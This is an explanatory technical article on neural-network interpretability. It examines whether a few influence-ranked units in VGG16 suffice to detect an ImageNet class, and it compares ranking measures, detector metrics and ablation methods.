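# Whether a few units can classify a category nearly as well as the full neural network

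## The claim and the measures used to test it

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each photograph to one category, or class, from a fixed list of classes such as pelican and chainsaw. It consists of thousands of simple computing elements, called units. Engineers assign one output unit to each class and leave the roles of the other units open. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until most of the network's answers are right, and any division of labour among those other units is a by-product. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment how much of the network any one class needs. The answer matters to anyone who wants to inspect or repair a network one class at a time, because a person can reasonably examine forty units but not four thousand.

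VGG16, an image classifier from the University of Oxford, is a common test subject. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes a family of these networks, and VGG16 is the version with sixteen layers. The first layer takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and each later layer takes the output of the layer before it. A *unit* is one element of a layer whose output an experimenter can read or set separately, and its *activation* is the value it outputs for a given image.

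The first thirteen layers are convolutional. Each unit in them is a small filter that slides across the image and outputs a grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Some researchers count every position in the grid as a separate neuron. Bau, Zhu and colleagues count the filter as one unit in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), and that convention is more useful here. The early convolutional layers have 64 units and the late ones have 512.

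Then come three fully connected layers, with 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 units. A unit in the first of these outputs a single number:

$$a_j = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i\Big)$$

The $x_i$ are the 25,088 inputs from the layer below (512 feature maps of 7 by 7). Training sets the unit's weights $w_{ji}$ and the constant $b_j$. Because of the maximum with zero, a unit's output is either zero (off) or positive (on). The last layer has one unit per class, and its thousand outputs are the class scores. A final step called softmax rescales these scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The network's answer is the class with the highest score.

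In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) claimed that a relatively small set of units in the first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 units and sits directly above the feature maps, is enough to tell members of a class from all other images. They called such a set the "essence" of the class. They argued that silencing the rest of the layer leaves a yes/no detector for that class that can match the full network and often beats it. They chose the units by influence, which is roughly how fast the class score changes when a unit's activation changes.

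### Local and distributed codes

The claim bears on an older argument about how networks, including biological ones, store categories. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) starts from the most straightforward scheme, which uses one computing element for each entity and is called a local representation. In a distributed representation, as course slides from the University of Toronto define it, many neurons represent each concept and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

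*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes two extremes: a code with a separate neuron for every stimulus, and a maximally dense code in which every neuron is needed to represent every input. Most real cases probably lie between them. If the 4,096-unit layer of VGG16 used a maximally dense code, keeping forty units and silencing the rest should leave nothing usable. Finding a small set of units that is enough to classify a category would at least rule out that extreme.

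Finding that a few units can classify a class nearly as well as the full network would not show that each class has its own private units. With 4,096 units and 1,000 classes, a layer could give each class only about four private units. If every class instead had a sufficient set of 41 units, one percent of the layer, the sets would have 41,000 places in total and the average unit would belong to about ten sets. Classes would therefore still share units, although the code would be far from dense.

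*Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014), a neuroscience paper, defines a local code as one in which activity above some threshold in a neuron indicates one particular entity and no other. By that standard, a unit that is active for both pelicans and herons is not a local unit for pelicans, however much it contributes to the pelican score. The paper notes that exclusivity is hard to check in a brain, since the experimenter would need stimuli that cover a large fraction of the concepts the subject knows. It is easier to check in a classifier, because the list of classes is finite and an experimenter can test all of them.

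*Optimal localist and distributed coding of spatiotemporal spike patterns* (2018) observes that the last layer of a typical supervised network contains exactly one neuron per category, and that training forces each neuron to respond more strongly to its own category. A single unit there stands for "pelican" because the network was designed that way, so this layer cannot be used to test the claim. The number of units per class can be discovered only in the layers below, where nobody imposed a code.

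### Sufficient sets and necessary sets

"A few units are enough" can mean two things. A set of units is *sufficient* for a class if the network still performs about as well on that class when every other unit in the layer outputs zero. A set is *necessary* if performance on the class collapses when those units output zero and the others are unchanged.

A unit can be sufficient for a classification without being necessary, or the reverse. If two units respond to pelicans in exactly the same way and the later layers need only one of them, either unit is sufficient and neither is necessary, because the other can replace it. Even a local code may contain such duplicates, since it can have several copies of each category-specific neuron. If the pelican score instead rises only when a unit for long beaks and a unit for open water are both active, each unit is necessary and neither is sufficient.

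Removing a set of units is the same as keeping only the units outside it, so a set is necessary when the rest of the layer is not sufficient. Some cases fall in between, since performance can drop by half, which is neither "about as well" nor a collapse. Tests of sufficiency and necessity therefore examine different cut-down networks, and the result of one does not settle the other. Finding one sufficient set also does not rule out others, because a layer of 4,096 units has $2^{4096}$ possible subsets and any experiment tries only a handful. Leino and colleagues define "essence" by sufficiency alone, although the everyday sense of the word suggests something unique and indispensable.

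### Four experimental designs

Experimenters have gone about the question in four ways.

- Keep a few units of a trained network and set the rest of the layer to zero. This can show that the few are sufficient for the network's own later layers, but it cannot show that the intact network depends on them, since a different few might have done as well.
- Remove a few units and leave the rest, a procedure known as ablation. This can show that the intact network needs those units. If performance survives, though, the experimenter cannot tell whether the units did nothing or whether others made up for the loss, and if it collapses, that does not show that the units would have been enough alone.
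- Train a read-out, which is a new and usually linear classifier, on the activations of a few chosen units. This can show that the units carry enough information to identify the class, but not that the network makes any use of it, because the read-out has its own freshly fitted weights in place of the network's later layers.
- Train the whole network from the start, or retrain it, so that each class depends on few units. This can show that such a network is possible and what it costs in accuracy, but it is no evidence that a network trained in the ordinary way ends up like that.

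Keeping units and removing them work well together as tests, since neither changes the trained weights. Bau and colleagues applied both to the same sets of units, setting outputs to zero without retraining the network. Zero is a fairly natural "off" value in VGG16, where a hidden unit outputs exactly zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, but it is a more arbitrary choice in networks whose units rarely output zero.

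Zeroing most of a layer gives the later layers inputs far from those they normally receive. VGG16 is somewhat prepared for this because Simonyan and Zisserman trained its first two fully connected layers with dropout, which switches off a random half of the units at each training step. But deliberately zeroing 99 percent of a layer is a much more severe change.

### Scoring a detector for a rare class

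A masked network, an intact network and a read-out become comparable once each acts as a yes/no detector for one class. For the intact network the conversion is mechanical: the answer is "yes" if the pelican score is the highest of the thousand, and "no" if any of the other 999 wins. Every image then falls into one of four boxes. A hit is a member that gets a yes, a miss is a member that gets a no, a false alarm is a non-member that gets a yes, and a correct rejection is a non-member that gets a no. Four measures follow from the counts:

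$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{recall} + \frac{\text{correct rejections}}{\text{correct rejections} + \text{false alarms}}\right)$$

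*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) explains recall and precision as estimates of two conditional probabilities. For a pelican classifier, recall estimates the probability that an image of a pelican is labeled a pelican, and precision estimates the probability that an image labeled a pelican is one. The two can differ greatly when the class is rare.

Every class is rare in this setting. VGG16 learned its thousand classes from ImageNet, a photo collection with a validation set of 50,000 images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) lists 50 validation images per class, so a pelican detector is tested on 50 images of pelicans and 49,950 images of other classes. The table gives four hypothetical detectors as examples.

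| Detector | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90.0% |
| 1% false-alarm rate | 40 | about 500 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 89.5% |
| Always yes | 50 | 49,950 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 50% |
| Always no | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The first two rows show that false alarms can reduce precision sharply while barely changing balanced accuracy. The second detector has a false-alarm rate of one percent, but one percent of 49,950 is about 500 images, far more than the 40 real pelicans. Precision falls from 80 percent to about 7 percent, while balanced accuracy changes by half a point. More than nine out of ten images that the second detector labels as pelicans are therefore something else, although its precision is still about seventy times the 0.1 percent expected from random guessing.

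Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is misleading here because it ranks the detector that always answers no, at 99.9 percent, above the detector with the one-percent false-alarm rate, at 99.0 percent. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, show the same reversal for a class that makes up one percent of the cases.

The always-yes row shows that recall alone can mislead, especially when an experimenter keeps only a few units. The experimenter may keep the units that raise the pelican score and silence those that support the other 999 classes. The cut-down network could then output "pelican" for nearly every image and have excellent recall. For this reason, Leino and colleagues counted a cut-down network as a success only if it had higher recall than the full network at comparable or better precision. The F1 score gives similar protection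 in a single number because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two. The always-yes detector has an F1 score of 0.002, whereas the ordinary average of its precision and recall is about 0.5.

Precision also depends on the mix of images in the test. If a fraction $\pi$ of the images belong to the class, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{recall}}{\pi \times \text{recall} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

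The same detector, with its one-percent false-alarm rate, has a precision of 99 percent on a test that is half pelicans. Baygin and colleagues trace this effect with recall fixed at 0.80 and the false-alarm rate at 10 percent. As the class shrinks from half of the cases to one in a thousand, precision drops from 0.889 to 0.008, while balanced accuracy stays at 0.850. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue from cases like this that precision is the better guide when non-members far outnumber members, because it reveals errors that are not visible in the other rates.

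Balanced accuracy is stable across classes of different sizes, which makes it useful for comparing them. Bau and colleagues use it for this kind of single-class test, where chance is 50 percent. But calculating precision from balanced accuracy requires knowing the two rates it averages. A detector that accepts 60 percent of the pelicans and nothing else scores 80 percent, with perfect precision. A detector that accepts 80 percent of the pelicans and 20 percent of everything else also scores 80 percent, but on the ImageNet validation set it would raise 9,990 false alarms for its 40 hits, a precision of 0.4 percent.

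Fifty members per class is also a small sample. Each image accounts for two percentage points of recall, and 40 hits out of 50 are compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.89 by the Wilson formula, a standard way to put error bars on a proportion.

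## How the units that matter for a class are ranked and isolated

A layer has too many subsets of units to test them all, so experimenters need a rule for choosing one. Leino and colleagues rank the units by their influence on the class, keep those at the top and bottom of the ranking, and silence the rest.

### From a trained network to a one-class detector

The procedure leaves every trained weight as it is. For a pelican detector it runs as follows.

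1. Cut the network at one layer. The lower part, $h$, turns an image $x$ into that layer's activations $z = h(x)$. The upper part, $g$, turns the activations into the output, so the whole network is $f(x) = g(h(x))$. Such a cut is a *slice*.
2. Choose the *quantity of interest*, a single number calculated from the output. Here it is the softmax output for pelican.
3. Choose the *distribution of interest*, the images over which to average. Here they are photographs of pelicans.
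4. For each image, calculate the partial derivative of the quantity with respect to each unit's activation. This is the rate at which the pelican output would change if that unit alone became slightly more active. The average over the images is the unit's influence.
5. Keep the $\alpha$ units with the largest positive influence and the $\beta$ units with the strongest negative influence. Set all the others to zero.
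6. Run new images through the cut-down network and read each output as "pelican" or "not pelican".

In symbols, the influence of unit $j$ over a distribution $P$ of images, and the cut-down network with mask $M$ (a one for each kept unit, a zero for each silenced one), are

$$\chi_j = \int \left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\right|_{h(x)} P(x)\,dx \qquad\qquad f_M(x) = g\big(h(x) * M\big)$$

where $*$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

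In the last step, Leino and colleagues reduce the thousand outputs to two numbers, the softmax output for the class and the sum of the other 999. If the larger number decides the answer, an image counts as a pelican only when its pelican output is above one half. This is stricter than requiring pelican to have the highest of the thousand outputs, since a class can rank first with an output of 0.4.

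The choices in steps 2 and 3 are up to the user and determine what the result explains. If the distribution is a single image, influence is the ordinary gradient for that image. If the quantity is the difference between two class scores, influence identifies the units that separate those classes. Leino and colleagues did this for "sports car" against "convertible" in a convolutional layer of VGG16, and in most of their pictures the most influential feature map responded to the top of the car.

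Averaging over a class could hide differences in which units matter for individual images. Leino and colleagues checked this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They switched off units in order of influence and measured how the score for the digit 3 fell, once with a separate ranking for each image and once with a single ranking for all the 3s. The two curves were very close, so the units that matter for 3s on average also matter for most individual 3s.

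There is no formula for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so Leino and colleagues try a grid of values and keep the pair that gives the best detector. The ranking depends only on derivatives, but the size of the set depends on how well the detectors perform. If the same images are used to choose the pair and to compute the final score, the score overstates the pair's performance.

The softmax output also shapes the ranking. If $s_k$ is the raw score of class $k$ and $p_k$ its softmax output, the derivative for class $i$ is

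$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = p_i\left(\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial z_j} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial z_j}\right)$$

The bracket compares the unit's effect on pelican with its effect on all the classes, each weighted by its current probability. On pelican photographs, the other classes with substantial probability are presumably other water birds, so the units with strong negative influence will mostly be ones that support those birds, and hardly ever ones that support chainsaws. The factor $p_i$ and the bracket also shrink the derivative toward zero when the network is almost certain of its answer, right or wrong, so images the network is unsure about dominate the average.

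### An example with three units

An example with three units and two classes, A and B, shows why step 5 keeps units of both signs. The units have weights (2, 0, 1) to the score of A and (0, 2, 1) to the score of B. An image of class A gives activations (2, 1, 5), and an image of class B gives (1, 2, 5). The full network classifies both images correctly, with a score of 9 for the right class and 7 for the other.

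Unit 3 is by far the most active unit, but it adds 5 to both scores on both images, so it never affects the choice. Its influence on the softmax output for A is exactly zero. On the A image, the three units' influences are about (0.21, −0.21, 0), proportional to the weight differences (2, −2, 0).

| Units kept | A image, score A : score B | B image, score A : score B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 9 : 7 | 7 : 9 | both right |
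| 3 | 5 : 5 | 5 : 5 | ties |
| 1 and 3 | 9 : 5 | 7 : 5 | wrongly accepts the B image |
| 1 | 4 : 0 | 2 : 0 | wrongly accepts the B image |
| 1 and 2 | 4 : 2 | 2 : 4 | both right |

Unit 1 has the largest positive influence, but a detector made from unit 1 alone accepts everything, because no remaining unit can raise the score of B. Adding unit 2, whose influence on A is negative, allows B to score higher than A when it should. Choosing the two units most active on A images would instead keep units 3 and 1, and that detector fails. Ranking units by mean activation takes the least computation, but its basic weakness is that a unit can be highly active for a class without helping to distinguish it. In the 2018 experiment, too, detectors built from the most active units did much worse than detectors built from units chosen by influence.

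The ranking in this example depends on the quantity of interest. The derivatives of the raw score of A are (2, 0, 1), which would rank unit 3 second and give unit 2 no influence.

Opposing contributions matter just as much in large networks. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added up what each component of a language model contributes to the score of the token (roughly, a word) it predicts. Across the models tested, contributions against the predicted token totalled a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. Accounting for one prediction therefore takes thousands of components if they are counted by absolute size, but dozens if they are counted by the signed total.

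Discarding the units in the middle of the ranking may also improve classification in itself. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) studied classifiers with two equally common classes. In its artificial data, each class had one reliable feature, and many noisy features all leaned toward class 1. When there was little training data, gradient descent gave the noisy features too much weight and the classifier predicted class 1 too often, but this bias shrank as the training set grew. Removing such weak features, chosen by their influence, from a VGG16 network that labels faces as "attractive" eliminated 95 percent of the bias in its predictions. Something similar might explain a one-class detector that beats the network it came from, although a thousand-class network is a different case from a two-class one.

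### What the axioms prove

Leino and colleagues justify using the average derivative with five axioms, which are conditions they think any reasonable measure should meet. Three of the axioms concern the inputs of a function.

- *Linear agreement*: if the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, the influence of an input is its weight.
- *Distributional marginality*: if two functions respond to an input at the same rate on every image that can occur in the distribution of interest, that input has the same influence in both. What the functions do on images outside the distribution is irrelevant.
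- *Distribution linearity*: the influence over a mixture of two sets of images is the corresponding mixture of the two influences.

Only one measure can satisfy these conditions. For a single image, the network can be replaced by a linear function with the same slope for the input in question. Linear agreement makes the input's influence on the linear function equal to that slope, and marginality gives it the same influence on the network. Distribution linearity then requires averaging these slopes over all the images.

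The remaining two axioms extend the result to units inside the network. Under *slice invariance*, a unit's influence stays the same however the experimenter divides up the rest of the network, as long as the unit computes the same function and has the same effect on the output. Under *preprocessing*, an internal unit that perfectly reproduces an input has the same influence as that input.

So anyone who accepts all five axioms must use the average derivative. The theorem has no bearing on whether the top-ranked units form the best set, because influence is a property of one unit at a time and describes small changes around the activations that actually occur. A mask makes a large change to thousands of units at once. It is easy to construct a case in which the two come apart. Let the output be

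$$g(z) = \min(z_1 + z_2,\; 1) + 0.01\,z_3$$

with all three activations equal to 1. The sum of the first two units is already past the ceiling, so a slight increase in either has no effect. The influences are (0, 0, 0.01), and the third unit comes first. Yet keeping only the third unit gives an output of 0.01, while keeping only the first gives 1, nearly the full 1.01. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, make this objection in general terms. They describe gradient measures, including the one used by Leino and colleagues, as inherently local even after averaging over many inputs, and therefore unreliable in highly nonlinear networks.

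The theorem supports using the ranking as a first guess, but detectors selected this way still have to be evaluated on their precision and recall.

### Conductance and the dispute over completeness

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed a rival measure that they call conductance. It starts from Integrated Gradients, an earlier method for finding out which pixels matter. The experimenter picks a neutral baseline image $x'$, usually a black one, brightens it step by step until it becomes the photograph $x$, and adds up the gradients on the way. Conductance counts the part of this total that passes through one hidden unit:

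$$\text{Cond}_j(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

with the derivatives taken at the intermediate image $x' + t(x - x')$. At each step, the formula multiplies the rate at which the output $F$ responds to the unit by the amount the unit actually moves. Influence contains only the rate.

The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the difference between the outputs for the photograph and the baseline, a property Dhamdhere and colleagues call *completeness*. In the three-unit example, if we measure the score difference A − B and use a baseline that gives zero activations, the conductances on the A image are (4, −2, 0). They sum to 2, the actual margin of 9 to 7, whereas the influences, (2, −2, 0), sum to zero. Conductance also works for the formula above that has a ceiling, because the path from zero crosses the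 region where the first two units still have an effect. It gives them 0.5 each and the third unit 0.01.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the measures on GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, treating each of its 5,484 filters as a unit. They created four tasks of five classes each, such as five kinds of water vessel, with about 30 training images and 20 test images per class. For each task, they selected the filters that scored highest for any of its classes and trained a new linear classifier on those filters alone. The table gives the classifier's accuracy over the four tasks. Random guessing would give 20 percent.

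| Ranking method | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5% | 48.5% | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Influence | 48.5% | 62.2% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| Gradient × activation | 56.9% | 76.0% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 68.9% | 81.6% | 86.0% | 87.8% |

Ten filters chosen by conductance did better than twenty chosen by influence. In another test, on 100 images, removing at most ten of the filters with the highest conductance from the intact network changed the predicted class for 97 images, whereas removing the ten with the highest influence changed it for 5.

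Influence did poorly in these tests, but the version tested is slightly different from the one that produces class experts. Dhamdhere and colleagues averaged the derivatives along the path from the black image to the photograph, whereas Leino and colleagues average them over real photographs of the class. The table also reports the accuracy of a read-out, so it doesn't show whether the network's own upper layers could work with the chosen filters alone.

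The two groups disagree about whether completeness should be a requirement. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a network that first turns an input $x$ into $y = -x$ and then outputs $y$. For an input of 1, the output is −1. The influence of the unit $y$ is +1, and they consider this sign plainly wrong because the unit is responsible for the entire negative output. They saw the same problem in a real network that judges whether reviews are positive. Influence had a correlation of −0.43 with the actual effect of removing each filter, compared with 0.88 for conductance.

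Leino and colleagues reply that attribution and influence are different things. Attribution divides up the network's existing output, so the shares should add up to the total. Influence measures how sensitive the output is to a change, and sensitivities need not add up to any particular total. They point out that some game-theoretic measures of voting power also fail to satisfy completeness, and that the path from a black image may pass through images unlike any in the data. They think both kinds of measure are probably useful.

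The wrong-sign example matters much less for choosing a mask, because VGG16's hidden units never output negative numbers. Switching off an active unit with positive influence therefore lowers the class output, at least to a first approximation. Influence can even work better than conductance. Suppose the A image in the three-unit example had activations (2, 0, 5). Unit 2 would then be inactive on A images and, if it stayed inactive along the whole path, would have zero conductance there. Its influence would still be negative, and the detector would still need it to reject B.

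A more serious weakness of influence is that it depends on the scale of a unit's weights. Multiplying a VGG16 hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes neither the function the network computes nor the unit's conductance, but it cuts the unit's influence to a tenth. The ranking therefore depends partly on the arbitrary scale of the weights that training produced. The problem is probably worse when a single ranking covers several layers, as in the tests by Dhamdhere and colleagues, than when it covers one.

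Further theorems are unlikely to end the dispute. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the original claims that Integrated Gradients is unique had a gap and needed an additional axiom. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) then derived the method from four separate sets of axioms, one of which includes completeness. Influence is therefore the only measure that satisfies one set of conditions, while Integrated Gradients is the only one that satisfies each of several others, and the choice between these sets depends on what the measure is for.

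Experimenters can also rank units by removing them one at a time, or by the Shapley value, which averages a unit's effect over many combinations of other units. Both methods take much more computation than computing a derivative.

### Masks learned by optimisation

All these methods score units separately and hope that the best-scoring ones work well together. A direct alternative is to search for the mask as a whole. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, freeze a trained network and attach an adjustable number to every weight, which determines the probability of keeping that weight. The probability starts at 0.9. At each training step they draw a random mask of ones and zeros from these probabilities, run the masked network on the task, and adjust the probabilities to reduce

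$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i l_i$$

where $l_i$ is the adjustable number for weight $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the pressure to drop weights. Rounding to one or zero has no useful derivative, so the training algorithm ignores the rounding when it calculates gradients. At the end, weights with a probability above one half stay and the rest go.

Their masks cover weights rather than units. They regard units as little more than wires, because two functions may share a unit but use different incoming weights. The number of weights in such a mask therefore can't be compared with the roughly 41 units of a class expert.

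For image classes, Csordás and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained one mask on all ten classes as a control and then ten more, each with one class left out of the training images. They reused the control's mask for the output layer, so that the missing class kept its connections there. In each case, accuracy dropped sharply on the missing class and barely changed on the others. Without the weights specific to "airplane", the network tended to misclassify airplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against a blue background.

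Csordás and colleagues conclude that each class depends on weights that no other class uses. Their evidence concerns whether these weights are necessary, not whether they are sufficient. When a mask is trained without airplanes, lowering the airplane output slightly improves its score, because airplane is never the right answer. Some of the drop in airplane accuracy may therefore come from this suppression rather than from the loss of weights used only for airplanes.

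Applying a learned mask can improve a network's performance. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained a small translation network on sentences in which phrases such as "on the table" only ever described the direct object. When such a phrase described the indirect object, the full network translated 47.0 percent of sentences correctly. A masked version of the same network translated 91.4 percent of test sentences of that type correctly, and 99.8 percent of ordinary ones. When the phrase described the subject, masking raised accuracy from zero to 57.0 percent. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, applied the same kind of mask training to image classifiers and obtained subnetworks that relied less on misleading cues such as the background.

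But these masks were trained on labelled examples of the task they later did very well on. Kumon and Yanaka trained their mask on one part of the new sentences and tested it on another. Training a mask adjusts one number per weight, which allows far more freedom than a sweep over $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so a good result is weaker evidence of how the original network was organised. Kumon and Yanaka cite earlier evidence that the mask itself learns little of the task, which partly addresses this concern.

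### What to put in place of a removed unit

Whichever ranking experimenters use, they must also choose what value the silenced units output. Leino and colleagues use zero. Other options are the unit's mean activation over a set of images (*mean ablation*) and its activation on another input drawn at random (*resample ablation*).

The choice of replacement values can change whether unit 1 is sufficient in the three-unit example. With zeros, unit 1 alone accepts both images, so it is not sufficient. If units 2 and 3 are instead set to their means over the two images, 1.5 and 5, the A image scores 9 to 8 for A and the B image scores 8 to 7 for B, so unit 1 alone gets both right. If the means come from A images only, unit 2 becomes 1 and the B image ends in a tie. With values from a randomly chosen image, the detector is right half the time and tied the other half.

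This happens because a constant activation works exactly like a change to the constants of the next layer. If the removed units output fixed values $a_j$, unit $k$ of the next layer behaves as if its own constant $b_k$ had become

$$b'_k = b_k + \sum_{j\ \text{removed}} w_{kj}\,a_j$$

Replacing the removed units' activations with zeros deprives the next layer of their entire usual contribution, including the part that is the same for every image. That loss may be small when forty units are removed, but it can be very large when four thousand are. The choice of replacement value therefore matters more in a test that keeps only a few units than in one that removes a few.

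Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage. Replacing an activation *deletes* the information that the unit carried about the input. It may also *spoof* the later layers, by giving them a value that suggests a different input or that contradicts the units still working. Only deletion reveals how important the unit was. To reduce spoofing, they replace the activation with the constant that does the least harm:

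$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,L\big(f_{z_j = a}(x),\, f(x)\big)\big]$$

$L$ measures how far the altered network's output is from the original. *Optimal ablation* replaces a unit's value with the constant that gives the lowest average $L$. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and its average $L$ cannot be lower than that of the best constant.

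They measured the difference in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1 percent of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7 percent of that under resampling and 33.0 percent of that under mean ablation. Most of the damage under the usual methods therefore came from spoofing.

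The effect was just as strong when a small part of the network was kept and the rest replaced. The best selection of 1,000 connections under optimal ablation departed from the full model 62 percent less than the best under mean ablation and 88 percent less than the best under resampling. A selection that other researchers had made by hand looked close to the best possible for its size under optimal ablation but poor under the other methods.

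Optimal ablation is not neutral either, because its constants have to be trained. *MIB* (2025), a set of benchmark tests for methods of this kind, starts from the mean activation and then adjusts the values for up to 1,000 steps. By the formula for $b'_k$, this amounts to retuning the constants of the next layer, which moves the experiment slightly toward a read-out. Ablating with zeros is harsher but adds nothing new to the network. Because zero is one of the constants the search could have chosen, a set of units that passes with zeros will do at least as well with the best constants, as measured by the loss the search minimises.

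In recent work on language models where researchers removed a small share of the units, the choice of what value replaced each unit's activation often made little difference. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) removes the 0.1 percent of neurons most relevant to a subject area. Accuracy fell more within that area than outside it, whether the replacement was zero, the mean, or a counterfactual value taken from a matched input that lacks the relevant content. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zero and mean replacement for the top one percent of units. The performance drops under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2. The two methods did nearly the same thing in those five models because the mean activations were almost zero, while in GPT-2 the means were often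 well away from zero.

The mean is not always the safer replacement value either. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), mean replacement hardly distinguished two groups of attention heads, the components that move information between words, because removing either group lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that mean replacement gave more variable results than zero and went back to zero for its main experiments. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) is more cautious and runs its main experiments once with zeros and once with means.

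## The 2018 experiment on one layer of an image classifier

Leino and colleagues ran their main test on the first fully connected layer of VGG16, using five randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For each class, they tried many values of α and β, the numbers of units kept from the top and bottom of the influence ranking. They called a masked network an *expert* if it had higher recall at comparable or better precision, and they found one for each class.

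| Class | Recall, full network | Recall, best mask by influence | Recall, best mask by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

They report a precision of 1.0 in all fifteen cases, so none of these detectors produced a false positive. Average recall rose from 0.46 for the full network to 0.81 for the experts. The gain was largest for chainsaws, where the full network detected about one in seven and the expert detected about five in seven.

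The paper reports that the best experts, whose recall is in the table, used less than a quarter of the layer, and that much smaller masks, down to about 1 percent of the layer or 41 units, could match the full network. The 95 percent recall for pelicans therefore belongs to the larger mask. The 41 units did about as well as the full network, which found 65 percent of the pelicans.

Masks built from the most active units were much weaker. The best of them still had higher recall than the full network in every class, but these masks needed at least half the layer to match it. At around 1 percent of the layer, their recall was zero in every case that Leino and colleagues tried, so the small experts depend on choosing the right units.

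### Switching units off in order of influence

The idea that a small set of units might be enough came from an experiment in which Leino and colleagues switched off units in the same layer, starting with the most influential, and recorded how the output for the predicted class fell. They averaged the curves over images from five randomly selected classes. They then repeated the experiment with pixels, ranked by Integrated Gradients. The output fell more steeply when they removed units than when they removed the same percentage of pixels.

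As in the test on handwritten digits, individual rankings of the units gave nearly the same curve as a single average ranking for the class. For pixels, the two kinds of ranking gave less similar curves. This is unsurprising, because a pelican's beak appears in different places in different photographs, while a unit this high in the network can respond to a beak wherever it is.

The steep drop shows that the top-ranked units matter to the class output, but it is weak evidence that they are necessary for correct classification, because the pelican output can fall from 0.9 to 0.5 and still be the highest of the thousand. Some of the contrast with pixels is also expected, since each of these units combines information from the whole image.

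The curves follow only the predicted class on its own images, so they cannot show whether the units are specific to that class, although Leino and colleagues also take the steepness as a sign that they are. The same units might be just as important for herons. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that one GoogLeNet filter that responds to glare and another that responds to red regions each had high conductance for images with different labels. Leino and colleagues do not report how much the masks for their five classes overlap, so it is unknown whether the pelican and sloth bear experts share many units.

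### How positive and negative units balance

The first version of the paper and the later conference version each contain a grid of F1 scores for one randomly selected class, with a cell for each pair of α and β. Unlike the table of best results, the grids include the masks that failed.

In the first version, a detector with no negative-influence units has F1 scores of 0, 0.39, 0.78, 0.82, 0.39, 0.08, 0.06 and 0 as the number of positive-influence units grows from 5 to 240. The fall after the peak of 0.82 looks odd because every added unit supports the class.

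The likely explanation is that, as in the three-unit example, the detector accepts almost every image because no units are left to favour the rival classes. If recall is therefore 1, an F1 score of 0.08 means that only about one in 24 accepted images belongs to the category. The highest score in the first grid, 0.92, came from a mask that kept 160 units from one end of the ranking and 320 from the other, together 12 percent of the layer.

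The two versions label the axes of the grid in opposite ways. The sequence above follows the later labelling, in which the columns give the number of positive-influence units. Judging by the pattern of scores, this labelling also appears to be right for the first grid. Under the earlier labelling, a detector made entirely of units that lower the pelican output would have reached an F1 score of 0.82, which is very hard to believe.

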